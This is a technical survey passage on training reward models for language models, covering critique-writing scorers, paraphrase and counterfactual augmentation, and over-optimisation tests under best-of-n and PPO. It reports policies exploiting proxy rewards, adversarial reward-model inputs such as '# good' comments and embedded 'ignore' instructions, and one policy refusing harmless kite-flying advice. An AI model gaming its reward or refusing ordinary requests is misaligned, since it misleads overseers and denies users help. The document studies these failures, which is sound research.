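Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, designed Direct Preference Heads (DPH) for small language models that write several answers to a prompt and then pick the best one. They started with a 551-million-parameter network they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They added a reward head, which takes the hidden state at the answer's end marker, passes it through a small extra network and returns a score.

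Their main loss gives each score its own target, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPH}} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(r^+) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-r^+) - \epsilon\log\sigma(r^-) - (1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(-r^-).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss is lowest when the preferred answer scores $\log(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ and the rejected one scores −2.2. They also tried a version that sets a target of 2.2 only for the gap between the two scores. Its formula is the same as GRAM's label-smoothed loss. This version was better at choosing how a passage continues, perhaps because several continuations can be plausible and a rejected one may not deserve a low score.

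Learning to score changes the hidden states, so two further terms are meant to protect the network's writing. One penalises movement away from the fine-tuned weights, $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{SFT}} \rVert^2.$$

With their $\lambda$ of 0.5, a weight that moves from 3 to 3.1 adds 0.0025 to the penalty. Ordinary weight decay would add 2.4 for the same weight and keep pulling it towards zero, which could erase what the network had learned.

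The other term is conservative DPO, which treats each label as possibly wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+, y^-) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^-, y^+).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.6, so the loss is lowest when the preferred answer has become $3^{1/0.6} \approx 6.2$ times as likely, relative to the rejected one, as it was in the reference model. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point. Conservative DPO still constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If training made the bleach warning 100 times less likely and the half-cup answer 624 times less likely, the loss would still be at its minimum, although the network would mostly write something else.

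Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović added the scoring loss and the conservative DPO loss with equal weight. They tested the network on language understanding (GLUE), reading comprehension (RACE) and seven sets of commonsense questions. They selected its answer from those supplied using either the average log-probability per token or the reward head's score.

| Training stage and method of choosing | GLUE | Commonsense | RACE |
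|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training, log-probability | 72.0 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
| After preference training, log-probability | 77.0 | 57.1 | 61.6 |
| After preference training, reward head | 78.6 | 60.2 | 62.5 |

The reward head did best on all three averages. About two-thirds of its advantage on commonsense came from one of the seven sets, HellaSwag, where it scored 59.4 and log-probability scored 44.8. It did worse than log-probability on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, scoring 68.8 against 72.4. The preference pairs included training examples from these benchmarks, so the results mostly cover familiar tasks and don't test any unseen combination.

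The paper's only evidence about generation is the improvement in the log-probability scores. This shows that the language-model head became better at recognising correct answers, but a network can do this and still write badly. The paper gives no samples, perplexity or divergence from the original network. It also has no run without either protective term, so it doesn't show whether those terms were needed.

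### Writing a critique before the score

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) presents CLoud, a reward model that uses its language-model head during scoring. CLoud writes a critique of an answer, and its reward head then scores the prompt, answer and critique together.

This could help with an unseen combination. If the critique of the numbered bleach warning includes the statement that the answer "correctly explains that bleach damages wool", it may resemble critiques of prose corrections from training, even though the answer's format is new. The network would still have to recognise the correction to write that critique. The reward head's input also includes the numbered answer, so the head could still rely on a shortcut based on format.

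CLoud's training has three steps. The network first learns to imitate critiques from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. It then writes its own critiques of all the training answers, which replace the larger model's. Finally, it trains on the preference pairs with these critiques attached:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$ is the negative log-probability of both critiques. Ankner and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The highest value worked best for the 8-billion-parameter model and the lowest for the 70-billion one.

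These weights are enormous compared with GRM's, which is equivalent to about 0.001 on the ordinary SFT loss. If each critique has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, the critique loss is 200, while the preference loss at a score gap of 1 is 0.313. CLoud can tolerate this because the network wrote the critiques itself. If $\tilde\pi$ is the network at the start of the last step and it samples critiques at its own probabilities, the average loss on one critique is

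$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \tilde\pi}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(c)\big] = H(\tilde\pi) + \text{KL}(\tilde\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(\tilde\pi)$ is constant, so only the KL divergence affects training, and it starts at 0. If the network gives "damages" a probability of 0.5 and "harms" 0.4, its critiques contain the two words in those proportions, and the effects of training on these critiques initially cancel on average. The critique loss therefore penalises changes to how the network writes critiques. With only one sampled critique per answer, the cancellation is approximate.

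On RewardBench, CLoud was more accurate than an ordinary reward model by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points at 70 billion. The training prompts came from two other datasets, so these gains held across a change of dataset. Using the larger model's critiques instead of the network's own in the last training step lowered accuracy by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 at 70 billion, which left the smaller CLoud model about a point below the ordinary one. The reward head receives only the network's own critiques when scoring, so it needs to learn from similar ones.

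The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique, because both kinds of model learned from the 405B model's preference labels but only CLoud learned from that model's detailed critiques as well. CLoud also does more computation for each score. Averaging the scores from up to 16 critiques added at most 0.70 points, and only on reasoning.

One of the paper's examples shows that a correct ranking doesn't require a correct critique. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, which is −2. The 8B model's critique accepted a wrong answer, −1, as the only valid solution. The reward head still scored the right answer higher, at 0.0027 against −0.0149. That gap implies only a 50.4% probability that the right answer is better, so the correct ranking may have been luck.

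A network can also benefit from critiques without being able to write them. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), other language models write the critiques, and the reward model, whose original output layer has been replaced, only takes them as input. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* introduces Critic-RM, which filters the network's own critiques for quality, then trains it both to write critiques and to predict rewards, gradually shifting weight from the first task to the second.

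*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the critiques in CLoud and Critic-RM are used mainly for scoring and are not meant as advice for improving an answer. A developer who wants to show these critiques to users would need to test the critiques separately.

### Training the policy and the reward model together

Since 2025, several systems have gone further and trained one network as both policy and reward model. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) starts from the observation that reinforcement learning on mathematics already produces many solutions labelled right or wrong. It uses them to teach the same network to judge solutions, by adding a verification objective to the usual one:

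$$J = J_{\text{RL}} + \lambda J_{\text{verify}}.$$

*SPARK* (2025) also reuses such solutions to train its policy as a generative reward model, and its objective penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to tasks without a checkable answer. For each prompt, the network writes eight outputs, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. For mathematics and coding problems, the reward comes from a program that checks the answer. On preference data, the network scores a set of answers, and its reward is the share of pairs it puts in the annotators' order minus the share it reverses. If it ranks four answers and gets one of the six pairs wrong, the reward is $5/6 - 1/6 = 0.67$. For open-ended instructions, the network scores its own eight answers, and those scores are the rewards. Training adds these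 instructions only after 100 steps, so that the network learns to judge answers before its scores affect its writing.

Lu and colleagues tested different mixtures of data on Qwen2.5-7B. AlpacaEval measures writing, with GPT-4o as the judge, and RewardBench measures ranking.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Mathematics | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.61 | 24.73 | 57.22 |
| Preferences and reasoning | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
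| Preferences and instructions | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| All three in equal parts | 44.84 | 35.66 | Not reported |

The AlpacaEval score of 44.84 and the RewardBench score of 85.15 come from different mixtures, although the paper's summary reports them together. The model with the higher RewardBench score wrote much worse than the base model, as measured by AlpacaEval.

A separate generative reward model trained only on preferences scored 83.55 on RewardBench, and a policy trained with it scored 42.24 on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues conclude that reasoning data improves judgement, but instructions gave nearly the same improvement without any reasoning data. Adding reasoning data also had no consistent effect on RewardBench's reasoning area. The reward model trained only on preferences scored 86.84 there, while one trained on equal parts preference and reasoning data scored 84.88, and one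 trained on twice as much preference data as reasoning data scored 87.67.

Lu and colleagues set the penalty on divergence from the base model to zero, so the network's writing could change freely during training. This may be risky with other base models. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to Llama-3.1-8B, training became unstable and performance collapsed, so they switched to a version with extra training on reasoning.

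If a developer only needs one set of weights in memory, LoRA is a simpler solution. The network scores answers when the added weights are switched on, and otherwise writes exactly as the base model does. The drawback is that the network must process each finished answer a second time to score it.

### Measuring what was preserved

Perplexity measures how well a network predicts text that it did not train on. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

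$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

If the average log-probability falls from −2.0 to −2.2, perplexity rises from 7.4 to 9.0. The tester should use several kinds of text, because training on chat answers can lower perplexity on chat while raising it on stories or code.

Perplexity can also improve when a network loses alternatives. Suppose the base model gives "damages" a probability of 0.5, "harms" 0.4 and everything else 0.1, and training changes these to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. On a text that uses "damages", perplexity at that token falls from 2 to 1.25. The KL divergence from the base model's probabilities detects the change:

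$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.32.$$

The tester can average this divergence over many positions, both in ordinary text and in answers written by the trained network, where small errors may accumulate. Divergence measures change rather than quality, so it also rises when the writing improves.

To measure quality, people should compare samples without knowing which network wrote them. Both networks should answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings, and the answers should appear in random order. With 500 prompts and no ties, a 50% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 54%, so a small loss of quality would go unnoticed. A language model can replace the human judges, but it should not be the network under test.

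Critiques need their own test. *EnGRICH* (2026) turns human feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist and matches it to the claims in a generated critique. If the critique makes $a$ claims, the checklist has $h$ items and the matches add up to $M$, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{a+h}.$$

A critique with five claims, three of which fully match items on a four-item checklist, scores $6/9 = 0.67$. A true claim that the human didn't mention lowers the score.

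Test results also depend on which language-model head the tester uses. If the network writes well with the head trained alongside the reward head but not with the base model's original head, it has kept its ability to write even though its hidden states have changed.

| Method | Evidence about writing | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Accuracy of scores only | Assumed |
| DPH | Log-probability choices among supplied answers | Partly measured |
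| CLoud | Example critiques, and accuracy of the scores based on them | Mostly assumed |
| URPO | AlpacaEval and mathematics scores, compared with the base model | Quality measured, divergence not |

Yang and colleagues say that GRM's text loss maintains its ability to generate text, but they don't report any of these measures for the reward model itself. The written answers they compare come from separate policies trained on its scores.

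### Does preserved writing improve judgement?

In GRM and DPH, the ability to write can't directly affect a score. If someone replaced the language-model head's weights with random numbers after training, the network would write nonsense, but the reward head would return the same scores. Any benefit must come from the hidden states that the two heads share.

Keeping those hidden states unchanged isn't enough either. A frozen base model writes exactly as before, but it had the lowest accuracy of the methods Yang and colleagues tested with 400,000 pairs. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović got mixed results from training reward heads on frozen Qwen models. With the 1.8B model, the reward head scored higher than log-probability on GLUE (59.2 versus 47.0) but lower on RACE (46.6 versus 68.1).

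They suggest that the frozen hidden states lack the features needed for long passages. But the log-probabilities came from the same frozen network, so it must have represented much of the relevant information somewhere. A likelier problem is that the log-probabilities are computed from the hidden states before every answer token, whereas the reward head uses only the last hidden state. Pretraining did little to make the network gather an assessment of the whole answer in that state.

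A model doesn't need to write well to judge well, either. The implicit reward model that Razin and colleagues trained on Hamiltonian cycles could check routes almost perfectly but never wrote a correct one. *URPO* gives a less artificial example: models trained on two data mixtures differed by 11.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 0.45 on RewardBench. A preserved ability to write may still indicate that useful hidden states have survived, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it causes better scoring.

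CLoud is different because the text it writes becomes part of the reward head's input. To separate the effect of this added input from the effect of the critique loss on the hidden states, an experimenter could train four reward models from the same critique-writing network on the same preference pairs. Two would train with the critique loss and two without it, and one model in each group would get critiques in its input. A frozen copy of the original network would write all the critiques, so both models that get critiques would see the same text even if one had lost the ability to write.

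Suppose these are the accuracies on corrections with numbered steps, after training without that combination.

| | No critique in the input | Critique in the input |
|---|---|---|
| No critique loss | 70% | 79% |
| Critique loss | 72% | 81% |

In this invented result, the critique loss adds 2 points and the critique itself adds 9. The experimenter would then measure perplexity, divergence and sample quality to check that the models without the critique loss write worse. Repeating the training on the control set would show whether either change narrows the gap caused by the missing pairs or just raises accuracy everywhere.

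The network that writes the critiques must not have been trained on critiques of corrections with numbered steps, or its critiques would carry information about the held-out combination. Finally, the experimenter could replace each critique with one of similar length about an unrelated answer and retrain. If accuracy stayed near 79%, the extra computation would explain the gain better than the content of the critiques.

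## Training on paraphrases and counterfactual pairs

Besides adding anchoring or text-generation losses, a developer can change the training data by rewriting answers and specifying how the new versions should score. A paraphrase should score about the same as the original. A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an answer, such as its tone or accuracy, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Small changes to familiar test items

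In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to items from RewardBench and tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of December 2024. Each transformation should leave the correct ranking unchanged. Some add fixed text, some imitate typos or translation errors, and others target mathematics, Python code or safety. The table shows accuracy before and after five of the transformations.

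| Transformation | GRM, 3B | Skywork-Reward, 8B | InternLM2, 20B | Skywork-Critic, 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one word from each text | 90% → 88% | 91% → 89% | 88% → 86% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase prompt and answers | 90% → 76% | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Quote the preferred answer above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 92% → 64% | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
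| Swap the formats of right and wrong mathematics answers | 93% → 80% | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| Add "# bad" to each line of the right program and "# good" to the wrong one | 96% → 10% | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The format swap comes closest to testing an unseen combination. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, right answers always put the result in a LaTeX box and wrong ones always put it under an "Answer" heading. The swap puts the results of correct solutions under the "Answer" heading. But nobody controlled which formats occurred in the models' training data, so the drops don't measure the effect of a combination missing from training.

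GRM's accuracy fell about as much on paraphrases as the Skywork model's. The two had different training data, so this comparison doesn't show whether GRM's text loss helped. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested later reward models on paraphrases and found the same problem.

### A penalty on score differences

To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every answer in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated conversations. Their model learns to predict ratings, so its ordinary loss is a squared error. They added a second term:

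$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r_\theta(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r_\theta(x,y) - r_\theta(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

Here $s$ is the rating, $\tilde{y}$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ is 10. Suppose the bleach warning is rated 3, and the model scores it 2.8 and its paraphrase 2.3. The rating error is 0.04 and the penalty is $10 \times 0.25 = 2.5$, for a total of 2.54.

They compared this with plain data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another answer with the same rating. In this example, its loss is $0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53$. If both scores fell to 2.3, the penalised loss would drop to 0.49, while the plain augmentation loss would rise to 0.98. With $\alpha = 10$, the penalty therefore favours consistent scores even when they are less accurate, which may explain the lower accuracy on unchanged items reported below.

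| RewardBench area | Unchanged items, ordinary | Unchanged items, penalty | Transformed items, ordinary | Transformed items, plain augmentation | Transformed items, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

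In chat, the penalty cut the drop in accuracy from 15.3 points to 7.9. Of that 7.4-point reduction, 3.1 points came from lower accuracy on the original items and 4.3 from higher accuracy on the transformed ones.

The benefit of training on paraphrases carried over to other kinds of changes. Across the tests other than paraphrasing, the average drop fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points in chat and from 17.1 to 8.9 in difficult chat. Surprisingly, the drop on paraphrases of difficult chat hardly changed (6.6 to 6.4 points). The penalty may have made the scores less sensitive to small changes in general, without teaching the model much about which wordings are equivalent.

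Safety was the exception, because the penalised model was less accurate than the ordinary one even on transformed items. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples, but they note that it has no explicit code or arithmetic either, yet reasoning improved. Training reduced the drop on paraphrased safety items from 11.8 to 3.9 points, but the loss of 5.7 points on unchanged items outweighed this gain in stability.

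The penalty also led the reward model to select better answers. When each model picked the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge preferred the penalised model's choice in up to 59% of comparisons. Among answers of nearly equal length, the figure was 57–58%. When the selected answers were used to train a policy, it was 52%, which is indistinguishable from an even split with only 100 to 250 comparisons. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and judged the answers, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

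### Edits as probes

*DynaCF* (2026) uses edited answers to set the weight of each preference pair. Before training, fixed rules edit the preferred answer by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition, shortening long answers, and replacing confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. During training, the current reward model compares each edited version with the original rejected answer.

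If the pair's score gap is $m$ and its $K$ edited versions have gaps $m_1, \dots, m_K$, the sensitivity $q$ and the pair's weight $u$ are

$$q = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0], \qquad u = \max(0.1,\ 1 - q).$$

The second term adds a penalty, $\mu$, for edits that reverse the ranking. Suppose the original gap is 1 and two edits change it to 0.7 and −0.1. The average change is 0.7, and half the edits reverse the ranking. With $\mu = 0.2$, the sensitivity is 0.8 and the weight is 0.2, which reduces the pair's Bradley–Terry loss from 0.313 to 0.063.

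The sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores. An edit that lowers the score gap from 4 to 3 gives the pair the minimum weight, although the predicted probability of the annotator's choice falls only from 98% to 95%.

The reward models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on three other benchmarks. One of these, RM-Bench, has a hard subset where superficial cues are a poor guide to quality.

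| Base model and training | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

The largest gains were on the hard part, where the ordinary 4B model did worse than guessing and DynaCF only brought it up to 50%. The gains on RewardBench 2 almost disappeared with the larger model. All of these tests change the dataset as a whole, so they don't isolate new combinations.

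Recomputing the weights throughout training raised the 4B model's overall RM-Bench score to 73.1, from 69.0 with ordinary training. Fixing them before training lowered it to 66.4, because an untrained reward head can't yet show which shortcuts the model will learn.

Adding a preference loss on the edited pairs lowered the average over the three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4, or to 73.8 with a larger weight. The experimenters conclude that the edits work better as probes than as training examples, though the differences are small and apply only to these rule-based edits.

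### Training on counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation trains on the edited answers and gives each new pair a label. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used it in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* to correct existing reward models' bias towards length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite rejected answers to exaggerate one of these features, and kept the original preferred answer as the preferred one.

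Each test pair consisted of two versions of the same answer, one with more of the feature, and three people judged which was better. The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of these pairs before the extra training and 32.5% afterwards. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These rises are uncertain because there were only 100 human-judged pairs per feature.

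How the pairs were built could explain the result for lists. In every new pair about lists, the worse answer contains the list, so the model learns to score lists lower when it should ignore the format. Yet the original models preferred lists about as often as people did. A reward model trained on these pairs might score a bleach warning too low because it is written in numbered steps.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, edit the features that should matter. A language model lists what makes a good answer to a given question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of these respects. The better version gets the preference label. The method, Crome, also uses ties, which here are two answers attached to an unrelated question, so that neither is of any use. If $\Delta$ is the score gap, the loss on a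 tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

It is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.127 at a gap of 2.

With Gemma-2-9B and the Bradley–Terry loss, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 85.5%. *RRM* (2024), an earlier augmentation method that aims to separate prompt-dependent signals from prompt-independent artefacts, reached 83.5%. Crome also raised the safety score from 69.3% to 84.1%, whereas safety fell under the paraphrase penalty. The model can learn what makes an answer harmful from a labelled rewrite, while a paraphrase adds no such information. However, the Crome and paraphrase-penalty studies used different training data and base models.

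Srivastava and colleagues also tested their models on a reconstruction of reWordBench. Adding ties of any kind gave better results than using labelled rewrites alone, but ties made from paraphrases were not the best on either benchmark. The best results on reWordBench came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style.

### Which combinations each method can reach

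When every training pair sets a polite, compliant answer against a curt refusal, the pairs don't show whether a polite refusal should beat a curt, compliant answer. The paraphrase penalty doesn't settle this either, because Wu and colleagues instructed their paraphraser to keep the style, so a polite answer stays polite and a compliant one stays compliant. A model that scores only politeness can therefore have a penalty of zero, and so can one that scores only compliance.

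Labelling a polite and a curt version of the same answer as a tie pushes the weight on politeness towards zero, and the curt compliant answer then scores higher. But this result reflects the developer's decision that politeness doesn't matter. Moya and colleagues show for a simplified DPO model that a tie's gradient is zero for the features its two answers share. Ties can therefore remove a feature's influence, but they can't teach a model how to weigh two features that both matter.

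If every pair has the same form, DynaCF can't resolve the conflict either. Neutralising the tone would change every gap by the same amount, so all the pairs would get the same weight and training would still increase the reward for both features equally.

The method helps if a few pairs separate the features. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs are of the original kind and 100 compare a curt compliant answer with a curt refusal. If all pairs have equal influence, ordinary training strengthens the model's preference for politeness and compliance in the ratio 900 to 1,000. If DynaCF reduces the weight of the 900 pairs to 0.1 and leaves the others at 1, the ratio becomes 90 to 190, and the model relies mainly on compliance.

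A labelled pair of a polite refusal and a curt compliant answer directly settles whether compliance outweighs politeness. The developer can create the two texts by rewriting an existing pair, but copying that pair's label would assume that compliance matters more. Someone therefore has to judge the new pair, as with the joke inside a condolence.

Rewriting existing answers, without new preference labels, can be enough to train a reward model to judge corrections with numbered steps. The developer could turn both answers in a prose pair into numbered steps and penalise any change in score. If one prose answer scores 1 point higher than the other and each numbered version scores within 0.2 of its original, the gap between the numbered versions must be at least 0.6. However, this trains the model on the missing combination, which can then no longer be used as an unseen test case. To find out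 whether training the model to ignore format in other texts also works for corrections, a tester could convert only recipes and assembly instructions, then measure accuracy on the withheld corrections. None of these studies ran such a test.

### Cost and the risk of erasing real differences

| Method | New labels | Extra work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase penalty | None | A rewrite of every answer and a second score in training | Lower accuracy on unchanged text |
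| DynaCF | None | Editing rules and 12–13% more computation | Discounting pairs in which style is the reason for the preference |
| Ties | A decision that the answers are equally good | Rewrites or unrelated questions | Erasing a feature that matters |
| Labelled counterfactual pairs | One per pair, from a person, a model or the editing rule | Rewriting, checking and more training pairs | Wrong labels and overcorrection |

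Developers can train on fewer ties by choosing them carefully. Moya and colleagues found that a tie has no effect if the model already scores the two answers equally. Choosing the ties with the largest score gaps reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as choosing ties at random, but required fewer of them.

Editing an answer's tone can also change its quality. Warmth is part of what makes a condolence good, so a flat version should score lower. DynaCF would treat that drop as a sign of a shortcut and give the pair less weight, so the model would learn less about warmth. DynaCF's safeguards are also weaker for conversation than for mathematics. An edited chat answer only has to share 55% of its tokens with the original, while an edited mathematics solution has to share 85% and keep every number. Srivastava and colleagues raise a similar concern that paraphrasing can accidentally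 change an answer's substance.

Counterfactual pairs also cover only the features someone chose to edit. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) for the finding that generic counterfactuals can fail because they aren't diverse enough.

### Combining the data with other losses

None of these studies adds an anchoring penalty or a text-generation loss to training on paraphrases or counterfactual pairs. The closest method is CARP, from *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). CARP tries to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer, and a smaller error suggests that the answer fits the prompt better. Pairs whose preferred answer fits better get more weight in training. With Gemma-2-9B, this raised accuracy on RewardBench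 from 83.2% to 86.8%. The representations come from a separate Llama model, so CARP doesn't keep the reward model's own hidden states close to those of the base model.

Lu and colleagues switch off the signal when the preferred answer fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one, because a safe refusal can look off-topic. The bleach warning might also look off-topic, since it rejects the question's premise.

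Anchoring and counterfactual pairs address different causes of failure, so their benefits could add up. Anchoring can preserve a representation of corrections that works in both formats, and the labelled pairs can train the reward head to use it. The two methods could also conflict if the pairs require distinctions that the base model represents poorly and a strong anchor keeps the hidden states from adapting.

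## Testing the reward model under best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

Accuracy on fixed pairs measures how often a reward model ranks preselected answers correctly. Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning favour high-scoring answers, including those the reward model scores too highly, even if such answers were rare in the test set.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model may give weight to features that many preferred answers share, such as politeness and detail, even on prompts where they don't matter. An optimiser can then combine all the rewarded features in one answer, even if no training pair contained them together. For the bleach question, the result might be a polite, detailed, numbered list of steps that would ruin the rug.

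### Best-of-n selection

In best-of-n selection, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights stay the same, but the kept answers have a different distribution from the policy's ordinary ones. The KL divergence between the two is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. Selection makes that answer $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. The derivation assumes that ties are rare. For $n = 405$, the divergence is $6.004 - 0.998 \approx 5.0$.

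Suppose the policy writes the numbered guide to using bleach in 1% of its attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores it above everything else.

| Answers per prompt | KL divergence | Chance of selecting the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 405 | 5.01 | 98% |

If a tester drew random pairs of answers from the same policy, only about 2% of the pairs would contain the guide, so the mistake would lower accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. But it would spoil almost every selection from 405 answers.

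Best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the original policy. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes the policy's weights and can make an answer common even if the original policy would almost never write it. Developers using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm, therefore often subtract a penalty from the reward that is proportional to the KL divergence from the original policy.

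### Testing with a gold model

Because human ratings at every stage of optimisation would be expensive, Yang and colleagues use a stronger "gold" reward model in place of annotators, a method they credit to Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The gold model labels the preference pairs, and other reward models, called proxies, are trained on those labels. The researchers then optimise answers against a proxy and score them with the gold model. If the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, the proxy is being over-optimised.

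"Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs" (2024) used best-of-n selection to test GRM, a reward model trained with an added text-generation loss. Each proxy reward model was trained on 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, and Gemma-2B-it generated answers to 1,000 other prompts. All scores were shifted to start at 0. With 405 answers per prompt, the answers selected by the 7B GRM had an average gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary 7B reward model. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 1 between two answers means a 73% probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred. For some of the other methods, gold scores levelled off or declined beyond a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 answers per prompt, although proxy scores kept rising.

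PPO exploited the proxies more than best-of-n did. The gold scores of the comparison methods began to fall early in training, while GRM's gold and proxy scores rose together. Yang and colleagues repeated both tests after randomly flipping 25% of the training labels. Most comparison methods over-optimised more severely, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't fall much afterwards. Random flips may be easier to handle than real annotation errors, which can favour a particular feature such as length.

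Label smoothing shows why reward models need testing under optimisation as well as on a benchmark. With Mistral-7B and 40,000 pairs, the label-smoothed model averaged 72.1% on RewardBench, ahead of 68.2% for the ordinary model. But in the optimisation tests with Mistral, its gold score dropped rapidly and it did worse than the other comparison methods. The proxy reward models in those tests were trained on different labels from the models scored on RewardBench, so the comparison is only approximate.

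### What the policies wrote

Some of the PPO outputs show the kinds of responses the reward models scored too highly. One user asked how to get a simple kite into the air. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model described the conversation in the third person and told the user to do some research. The policy trained with the margin loss declined to give specific instructions and warned about safety. A third policy, trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models, kept repeating the same words.

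Using the ensemble's average score produced a good answer about kites, but an answer to a quiz question about the Eagles ended with one word repeated many times. Yang and colleagues chose these examples, so the examples don't show how common each fault was. The refusal combines safety warnings with a harmless hobby. The training pairs may not have included this combination, but nobody checked them for it.

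### How far to trust the GRM results

The gold model was a version of Mistral-7B trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the proxies' training pairs and the test prompts. The 7B proxies were also built on Mistral. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit biases from their base models, so the gold model and these proxies may share mistakes that the test can't detect. The gold model can also incorrectly score the unfamiliar text that optimisation produces.

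A comparison on 100 prompts partly addresses this problem. GPT-4o judged the policy trained with GRM against the one trained with the ordinary reward model.

| Base of the reward models | GRM wins | Ties | GRM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 68% | 5% | 27% |
| Mistral-7B | 73% | 6% | 21% |

GRM leads by 41 points for Gemma and 52 for Mistral, each with a 95% interval of about ±17 points. Sampling error therefore doesn't explain the lead, but the published results don't show how much it would vary between training runs.

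Yang and colleagues also set PPO's KL penalty to zero. This makes the test harder, but it may overstate how much GRM would help a developer who normally uses a penalty. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model had already deteriorated, as measured by the gold score, and this explains part of GRM's advantage. The prompts came from the same source as the training data, and the main shift was in the policy's answers. The study did not withhold any chosen combination of linguistic patterns from training.

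### Keeping the scores centred

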